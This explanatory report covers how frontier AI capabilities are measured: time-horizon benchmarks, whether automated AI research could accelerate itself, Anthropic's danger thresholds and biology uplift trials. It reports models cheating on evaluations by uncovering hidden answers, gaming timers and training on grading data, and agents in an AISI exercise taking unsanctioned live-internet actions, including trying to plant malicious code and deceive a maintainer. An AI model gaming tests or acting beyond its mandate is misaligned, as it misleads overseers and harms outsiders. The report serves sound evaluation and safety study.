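By then METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models well. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The following month, METR (2026) published three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In some attempts, the model exploited flaws in the test to uncover hidden answers.

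| How METR treats attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by more than four and a half doublings. At five index points per doubling, that is about 23 points, or a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as success had made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon rose only to 3 hours and 50 minutes. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks.

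The cheating makes the horizon harder to use as a measure of autonomy. METR has good reason to disqualify these attempts, since a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the work. But a system operating on its own wouldn't have to follow the rules of a test, and some shortcuts that METR counts as failures might help it, though skill at exploiting badly designed tests may be of little use for keeping hundreds of computers running.

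Even a precise horizon would measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can operate alone. METR notes that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon is also an average over varied tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A system with a long horizon could therefore fail every time at a task it needs to complete, such as keeping access to a new machine.

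METR's tasks leave out much of what would make it hard for an AI system to keep itself running. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of how the tasks differ from real work: they involve no other agents, few require careful use of scarce resources, and very few penalize mistakes. A self-running system would face defenders who react to it, would have to pay for or seize everything it used, and could lose machines through one careless action. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing about AI's wider effects from the benchmark. That goes too far, since long software tasks require an agent to plan and correct errors, but the objection is strong where people are working against the agent.

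Equal steps on a graph of doublings also don't always represent equal improvements in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

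METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update showed continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgement. Poor judgement could matter more than slow work for a system that has to decide which risks to take with its own machines.

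### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

In July 2026, agents in a government test acted against real people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

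AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Other agents acted the same way even when they had the information they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise.

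The incident is good evidence that an agent can pursue a plan involving real people without step-by-step direction, but poor evidence that an agent could keep itself running, because AISI supplied the computers and ended every run within an hour of the alert. Unlike the models in the Hugging Face incident, these agents did not try to escape their test environment, and AISI attributes their actions to persistence at the task it had set them. The incident therefore cannot be used to estimate how fast a system could acquire machines or how long it could hold them.

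One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, so nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

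## At what point would automated AI research speed itself up?

METR thinks automating AI research is the other ability that would make an AI takeover much more plausible. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If a better system finds the next improvement sooner, and that improvement leads to another sooner still, progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed number of people and chips. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress could slow down even if AI did all the research, if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

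### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

Efficiency is a common measure of progress in AI software. When it doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) call r the returns to research and treat it as the core parameter of the question.

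Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. For efficiency to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With an r of 1.2 that is 0.89, and progress accelerates. With an r of 0.8 it is 1.19, and progress slows down. At exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. This table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

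| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.8 years | 12 years | 476 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.6 years | 5.9 years | 27 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.5 years | 4.3 years | 9.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.3 years | 3.1 years | 4.4 years |

In the long run, r = 1 is a sharp boundary. With an r of 1.2, any number of doublings takes less than 55 months in total, so in theory efficiency becomes infinite before then, which never happens with an r of 0.95. Yet the first three doublings take only about five weeks longer with an r of 0.95 than with an r of 1.05. Ten doublings are plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings. Thirty doublings would be a billionfold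 improvement, and software may well reach a limit before that.

A capability index would be almost useless for telling these cases apart early on. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. Software progress would then add 8.7 points a year over the first three doublings with an r of 0.95, and 9.3 with an r of 1.05. A single model's score is uncertain by about three points either way.

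The infinity in the formula also depends on doubling times shrinking toward zero. With an r of 1.2, the tenth doubling takes about two months and the thirtieth less than a week. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, acceleration ends around the seventeenth doubling, nearly four years in, and efficiency then doubles every month. That is still extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), makes the general point that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. He thinks economists' models have made that outcome look easier to reach than it is, and draws attention to growth faster than exponential but never infinite.

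*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same boundary with a reproduction number, which is how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average, like the multiplication factor k in a chain reaction. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers speed up a lab's progress without changing this number, so fast progress alone is not evidence that the research is speeding itself up. If a lab in the table started with twice as much research capacity, its first doubling would take three months instead of six, but its second would still take 0.89 or 1.19 times as long as the first.

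The number can also be above one for an industry even when it is below one for every company in it. If each improvement at a lab leads to 0.6 further improvements there and, because others copy it, 0.6 elsewhere, the industry's number is 1.2. A regulator who examined each lab separately would find only 0.6.

### How strong the loop is now

AI does not yet do all the research, so doubling efficiency doesn't double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying r by the percentage gain in research effort that comes from each 1% gain in efficiency. The product is the strength of the loop, and progress sustains its own acceleration when it is above 1. If a 1% gain in efficiency raised research effort by only 0.5%, r would have to be above 2.

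They take r to be about 1, because efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so have the main research inputs, staff and chips. At that value, research effort has to double each time efficiency does. Spread over 4.5 index points, that doubling requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model made the company's research 15% more productive.

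The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives 9% a point, or a loop strength of about 0.56. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI was still doubtful. For a loop strength of one, AI would have had to make the staff about 12 times as productive over the same 16 points. The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, which would give a loop strength of 0.14 to 0.28.

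These are averages over more than a year, and the current value may be higher. If the fourfold gain came from one doubling over the first 11 points and another over the last five, the recent value would be 14% per point, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

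The value of r matters just as much, and published estimates of software progress vary widely. The next table still assumes that research inputs triple each year and shows what some of the estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues would imply.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training phase, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
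| Main training phase | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages, estimate from 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, the threshold is 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would already exceed it. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold, which would lower r again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on this, so r could plausibly be above or below one.

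Eth and Davidson concluded in 2025 that a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone was plausible. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modelled its speed and size in more detail. Both papers rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their estimates of r don't independently confirm each other. In other industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

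### What could break the loop

Even a loop with a strength above one could weaken as it ran. The most obvious constraint is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing power for the final training runs of its products, and most of the rest for experiments. Ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips would each have a tenth as much computing power for their tests. More efficient software reduces the computing power each test needs, so the shortage could ease if researchers could try out ideas on small models. An attempt to measure how far extra labour can make up for scarce experiments gave inconclusive results.

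Some evidence suggests that small models are a poor guide to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that many software improvements bring larger gains in large models, so their benefit depends on having more chips. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme case of this dependence, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is software quality and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect.

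A similar limit applies if AI can improve only some of the software. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI learns to make one of them cheaper. Cutting the cost of that process to a tenth reduces the total by 45%, and making it free reduces the total by 50%. Progress would look self-sustaining for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect the largest gains where results are quick to check, such as making a finished model run faster. New kinds of model are harder to check.

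Data and human judgement could also become scarce. If most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, as the researcher Beren Millidge has argued, a loop that improves only code would soon run short of training data. AI systems might also help produce that data, for instance by designing practice tasks for other models. If AI systems carry out research well but choose poor questions, people would still have to choose the questions, and that would be the slowest part of the work.

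The acceleration might also be confined to abilities such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answers. Those abilities would be enough to sustain it, because they produce better algorithms. A benchmark index that is weighted towards mathematics and reasoning could then rise very fast while abilities such as running a business or handling a virus improved slowly.

Money has the opposite effect. A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, so a software loop with a strength below one could still be part of a larger loop whose total strength exceeds one. This larger loop is slower because power stations and data centres take years to build, and some are never finished. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

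None of these obstacles is certain to hold. In a METR (2026) note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that the evidence for any one obstacle is not overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They consider the effect of better models on the rate of software progress the most uncertain link, and they describe their calibration as a loose first draft.

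### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has turned this concern into a capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that a model should cross this threshold early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme.

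Doubling the pace requires a much weaker loop than a self-sustaining acceleration does. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, suppose that staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate and the loop has a constant strength k below one. Progress eventually runs at

1 / (1 − k)

times the pace it would have without the loop, which is the same sum as for a chain reaction that dies out. The pace doubles at a k of 0.5 and is ten times as fast at 0.9. Their figure of 0.56 would be just enough for an eventual doubling, though it rests on the fourfold estimate that they think is too high.

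Anthropic's threshold concerns AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up that comes from AI doing the research. A lab's overall pace is the wrong measure because it also depends on how many people and chips the lab has. According to the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds about 10 points to the ECI, and a tripling of software efficiency adds about 7. The total of 17 is a little above the ECI's actual rise of 14 or 15 points a year. If a new data centre allowed a lab to increase its training compute 20-fold in one year, the index would rise by about 27 points with no contribution from AI.

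By the same figures, faster research doesn't produce equally faster progress. If training compute keeps growing as before, software efficiency has to improve about 3.4 times as fast for the overall pace to double, which means rising 40-fold in a year instead of threefold.

### A continuous index as a test of the threshold

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it looked for such a doubling using its internal version of the ECI, a capability index. This is the clearest case of a developer using a continuous score to test a danger threshold. The company kept only the models that had set a new company record on the index, chose one as a breakpoint, and fitted a straight line on either side. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 would mean that the pace had doubled.

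Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The highest ratio came from putting the break at Claude Opus 4.6. Only Mythos Preview comes after that break, so the later slope depends almost entirely on the gap between two models released two months apart. If they had come out three months apart with the same scores, the ratio would have been about 2.9. A similar method used by Ho and colleagues often produced false alarms, so a bend at a single model needs other evidence.

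Anthropic uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out acceleration by AI. If general progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up. If it has, the company must investigate why. This reasoning is sound as long as the other inputs keep growing at their usual rate. If growth in training compute fell from 4.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year just as AI doubled the rate of software progress, the index would continue to rise at about 17 points a year, and the test would miss AI's contribution.

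It would also take time to detect a real doubling. If the trend went from 14 to 28 points a year, a model released three months later would be only 3.5 points above the old line, about the margin of error that Anthropic gives for a single model.

With ratios this high, the test could not rule out a doubling, so Anthropic needed other evidence to explain the bend, which it attributed to human research. The staff who made the main advances said in interviews that the older, weaker AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the advances are secret. It gave outside reviewers more detail. Interviews can establish who had an important idea more easily than how much AI helped to test it through many small contributions.

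Any AI help that went into Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend could not show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research. That effect would appear only in its successors. Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the old trend line, but it came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, so it can't have benefited much from Mythos Preview.

In its third argument, Anthropic estimates that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported less than doubles the pace of overall progress, because testing ideas at scale also takes computing power. Doubling the pace, it says, would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If pace rises as a power of productivity, those figures give an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. But the conclusion is sensitive to that exponent. At 0.4, the same gain would make progress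 1.7 times as fast, and a productivity gain of less than sixfold would be enough to double the pace. Anthropic doesn't publish the calculation behind its estimate.

When Anthropic checked early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, it also found that the model had contributed less than claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that the check was biased, because it followed up claims of large contributions but not cases where people might have overlooked one.

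### Tasks, a survey and everyday use

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks as another rule-out test, but Mythos Preview did so well that they can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. For three of them, Anthropic had set a level that it considers equivalent to 40 hours of expert work:

| Task | Mythos Preview | 40-hour level |
|---|---|---|
| Make a low-level chip program run faster | 399 times faster | 300 times faster |
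| Forecast a series of numbers (lower error is better) | 4.55 | Below 5.3 |
| Write a compiler that passes complex tests | 77% | 90% |

The model also found two new ways to cheat. It moved work outside the timed part of a program, and it trained a forecasting model on the data meant for grading it. Anthropic excluded those attempts. The remaining results show that the model can outperform a week of expert work on some well-defined problems with a clear score, which most research lacks.

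An outside test came somewhat closer to real research. Mythos Preview worked on an unpublished machine-learning problem and rediscovered four of its five main insights, work that would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Opus 4.6 had found two. Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly and was overconfident in its conclusions, and answers to this problem were unusually easy to check.

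With the task suite exhausted, Anthropic asked 18 employees about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, one in 18 would be compatible with a true share between almost zero and about 27%. Anthropic suspects the numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the staff, as they did after such discussions about the previous model. The survey also asked about a much lower bar than the threshold, which requires a model to replace the entire research staff, including the most senior.

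Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The decision rested mainly on the experience of staff who had used the model heavily and didn't think it was close to replacing them. In one example, the model had finished speeding up a program but ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code. It recorded a lucky measurement as a new best, though a careful junior scientist would know that this wasn't an improvement.

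### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that only evidence from inside AI companies can. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. These scores show that models can do a task researchers need, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

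The inside evidence has grown quickly. Almost all of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and outsiders can't check it:

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than a person | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
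| Code merged per engineer per day | About eight times the 2024 level by mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity compared with no AI | About four times | Anthropic's staff, about themselves |
| Productivity gain of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates, in METR's survey |

The figures for work that Claude leads come from a September 2026 Anthropic post about measuring the pace of AI development. People still supervise this work, so it doesn't meet the condition of replacing the research staff. A simple calculation also limits how much it could speed up research. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. With 26% of the work, that is 1.35 times. Doubling the speed would take 50%, and raising it tenfold would take 90%. The calculation assumes that the share reflects the time people would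 have needed. If Claude mostly leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started, the effect on speed could be smaller.

The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so it could reach 50% soon, and the speed of the remaining human work would then matter more and more. So far, progress hasn't sped up to match. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace. That same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's models had improved little on real research tasks, even as their scores on other tests rose.

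## Why do biology test scores leave the danger threshold undecided?

A developer can test whether a model can break into a simulated network, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so researchers have to test the stages that would lead up to one. A model must know the science, and a person must get a workable plan from it, carry out the plan in a laboratory, and then use the result to hurt people. Models now outscore experts on tests of knowledge, and they help people write better plans. Only one large trial has covered laboratory work, and nobody has measured how much more harm would result if models made people more successful in the laboratory.

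### From exam scores to a plan

On a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions written for AISI, people with doctorates average 38%. AISI found that the best models passed that mark in early 2024 and were up to 60% above it by 2025, which would be a score of about 61%. Anthropic has harder tests, and for each one it names a score that it considers notable:

| | Virology questions with images | Long virology task 1 | Long virology task 2 |
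|---|---|---|---|
| Notable score | 22% (expert average) | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 79% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 81% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 77% | 91% |

Mythos 5 scores higher than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's general index, but it scored slightly lower on all three tests and fell below the notable score on one. Anthropic attributes the drop on the long tasks to shorter answers, which omit small steps that earn marks, and doesn't think the model is less able. A developer who relied on the first long task alone would have rated the stronger model as the safer one.

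Tests of planning measure something closer to the danger. When AISI asked non-experts to write a plan for a virology experiment, the odds of a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with a leading model as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The practical difference depends on how many people succeed with the internet alone. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 34% of the AI group would have, and if half had, 82% would have. AISI scored the plans against a marking guide and checked only some AI-written plans in a real laboratory.

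Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Graders checked each plan for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and people using Opus 4.6 made 6.6. An earlier group using Opus 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.6, averaged only 5.6, though its members could spread their hours over four days instead of three. The best plans still contained two of these errors.

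The average number of errors is a poor guide to how close people are to a plan that works. If all 18 possible errors were equally likely and independent, people who averaged 4.3 errors would write a flawless plan 0.7% of the time. At an average of 1.8, the level Anthropic considers notable, they would do so 15% of the time, about 20 times as often. They would still have to carry out the procedure, which Anthropic says is difficult for experts.

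### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, working through five tasks without a teacher. For the study *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus was harmless.

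Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete it with AI and 12% without.

The trial showed no large benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule one out. If AI had doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the AI group would have finished, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The chance of detecting a tripling was 73%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

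Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered beforehand. It makes a tenfold uplift look unlikely for users and models like these, but a 2.62-fold uplift would still raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to 17%.

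Small gains on single tasks could also multiply. If three independent tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become 2.9 times as likely. There is no sign of this in the trial, where the same statistical model estimates a gain of only 1.32 times for the core sequence. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. With more time, that lead might have led to more completed sequences.

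The results suggest several reasons why models with high exam scores helped novices so little. Experts write the exam questions, but a novice has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which makes sense for hands-on skills that people learn by watching someone do them.

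None of this applies directly to the models of 2026. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks, and Claude Fable 5 is roughly ten months of progress ahead of it on the ECI. Newer models may avoid many of the errors with DNA sequences, since Mythos 5 matches leading specialists on one short test of designing them, but they may be less help to a person who keeps contaminating the cells. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with newer models.

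The trial was also much easier than a real project would be. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

The link between laboratory success and harm is guesswork. Suppose that ten groups a year tried to make a weapon and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of success. Multiplying each group's chance by 1.42 would raise the yearly chance of at least one success from 0.10% to 0.14%. Whether that is tolerable depends mostly on how many people an attack would kill, which no trial with a harmless virus can measure.

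### Two thresholds for weapons

Anthropic judges its models against two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons and teams with far more expertise and money. Anthropic has given the same two answers for several models in a row, with varying confidence:

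| Model | Date (2026) | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Hard to be confident, protected anyway | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5 | June | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but near the border |
| Opus 5 | July | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5.1 | Early September | Crossed | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Opus 5.5 | Late September | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |

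Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos Preview helped with planning an attack. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic had said it would regard a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1, yet it wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes this threshold. This caution is reasonable because CB-1 is about what people with basic training could achieve, while the people in Anthropic's own trials had doctorates and the only large laboratory trial with novices used older models.

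Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. A criminal in 2026 could use many other models, so one more release adds less danger than Anthropic's measure suggests.

Anthropic changed the wording of the CB-2 threshold between April and June. In April, a model crossed it by giving "significant help" to expert-backed teams that wanted to make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, read literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make experts generally more productive. Anthropic had meant much greater help, like constant access to a world-leading specialist. By June, the definition required a model to substitute for such specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes.

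The new wording matches what Anthropic said in April it had intended, but it changes the result for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks the model can probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on new weapons and materially improve the team's chances of success. On a literal reading, the model would have crossed the April threshold, but it falls short of the June one.

The best evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise in protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant disease, each worked with a partner skilled at using AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team, and graders estimated that the teams had done 40 to 95 working days' work in 16 hours. But with only six teams, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five even if all the teams were equally good. No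 teams did the exercise without AI for comparison, so the estimate of time saved depends on the graders' judgement.

Anthropic gave more weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely proposed ideas that reviewers considered new, and its judgement was poor: it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and continued anyway. In another exercise, five teams without the relevant expertise tried to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work, so even the expert ratings are opinions about untested designs.

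*Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside analysis of the next model, Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The conclusion may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons, and no independent group had verified it. The review also argues that Anthropic gave the model too small a budget on an automated test of sequence design. Both criticisms are fair, and the second means that the model's score on that test may understate what it can do.

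Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on many general tests. But Anthropic found only modest differences between the two on biology, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Judgement may therefore be the last ability a model needs to reach CB-2, and general scores are a poor guide to when models will gain it.

### Protection before proof

Anthropic has added safeguards without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. In 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. It now treats a leading model as having reached CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence that it hasn't. It went further with Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, restricting its use for advanced biology research even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2.

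A trial would take too long. Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after their trial began, when the newest models in it were already six months old. If a trial of Opus 5.5 started on the model's release date and took as long, its results would come out in May 2027, probably after the release of several newer models.

Early protection can also be worthwhile when a model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. Suppose safeguards cost researchers 100 million dollars a year in lost work. If the model has crossed the threshold, they prevent a 1-trillion-dollar disaster that would otherwise have a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, which saves 1 billion dollars a year on average. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10%. These figures are invented, and the required chance would be higher if the disaster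 were smaller or the safeguards less effective.

The safeguards do burden researchers. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that the filters caught a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Most of the original blocks were therefore on questions that Anthropic later decided to allow. If the burden on researchers in the invented example also fell by 85% and the safeguards stayed equally effective, they would be worthwhile at a probability of only 1.5%.

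Blocking questions still somewhat hinders people who study viruses and poisons for good reasons. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked question goes to an older model, so they usually get a weaker answer rather than none. Organisations can also apply for fuller access through a life sciences verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

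Acting early looks like the better choice here, mainly because its mistakes are easier to reverse. Anthropic could loosen its filters after two months, but it could not take back help an attacker had already received. But the filters do little against a government that steals the model's weights, and Anthropic thinks a highly capable state would have a significant chance of succeeding if it made a determined attempt. They also don't apply to other companies' open models. If those are four to eight months behind, as AISI estimated for 2025, filters on the leading models delay wide access to the same abilities by only about that long.

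## Should safety rules use thresholds, graded measures or both?

Anthropic's practice of protecting models before anyone has proved them dangerous grew out of if-then commitments, which AI companies began to make in 2023. In such a commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing. By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed rules of this kind, but none had explained how it chose its thresholds.

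### From a threat to a threshold

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed a method for choosing them. Holden Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies and now works at Anthropic. He uses the word tripwire for an ability that should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards, and gives five conditions that a good one meets:

- There is a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm.
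- The safeguards are hard to build. If a fix is quick and cheap, a company can adopt it at once and needs no rule.
- Without the safeguards, there is a real chance of damage above 100 billion dollars, or a substantial chance of damage above 10 billion.
- The description is exact enough for someone to design a test from it.
- The ability could arrive fairly soon.

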